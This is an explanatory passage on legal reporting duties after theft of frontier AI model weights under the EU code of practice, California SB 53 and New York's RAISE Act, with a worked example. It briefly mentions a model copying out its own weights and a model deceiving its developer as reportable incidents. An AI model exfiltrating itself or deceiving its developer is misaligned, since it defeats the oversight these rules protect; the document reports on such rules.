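*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The AI Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they sign the code. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these providers since 2 August 2026.

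*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to report exfiltration, whether an outsider takes the weights or a model copies them out by itself. Its definition includes unauthorised access as well as transfer, so a developer can't wait for proof that the weights were transferred. The first report is due within five days of the developer reasonably suspecting that its model was involved, and it gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, even if the thief still has the weights.

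The code also requires signatories to protect unreleased weights by keeping a register of every device and location that stores a copy, raising an alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and encrypting weights in storage and in transit. They must also limit how many people have direct access and check the backgrounds of staff who might get it. The register and alerts would help an investigator reconstruct a theft. These security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. The code describes non-state attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, far less than a leading state could spend.

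California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a reportable theft much more narrowly, as one that results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe, injury or death from a loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

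New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the RAISE Act, uses the same definition, and its *Section 1422* (2026) sets the shorter deadline. New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states also require these developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Illinois will have a similar law, with independent audits, from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

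Suppose a developer that has signed the EU code discovers on Monday, 4 January 2027 that someone has copied its best model. Nobody is hurt. If the theft is a serious breach, the developer has to report it to the EU's AI Office by Saturday. The incident rules in California and New York don't require a report at this point. If criminals later use the stolen model and injure someone, the developer has 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California, starting once it learns enough about the injury and its cause.

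By that time the authorities have lost the weeks in which they could have traced the thief or warned likely targets. If the two states wanted to avoid many reports of minor incidents, they could have covered only the theft of complete weights. Neither law would clearly have covered OpenAI's 2023 breach, since the intruder took design details and nobody was injured. Under the EU code, coverage would depend on whether those details count as "associated assets" of a model, a term that the code's definition of exfiltration includes but doesn't explain.

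The insurer has no duties under these rules. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself make a company a covered developer. But if customers' details leak, the insurer may have to notify regulators and customers under data-protection and insurance law. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach, so the insurer may have to file its first report before its provider has finished investigating.
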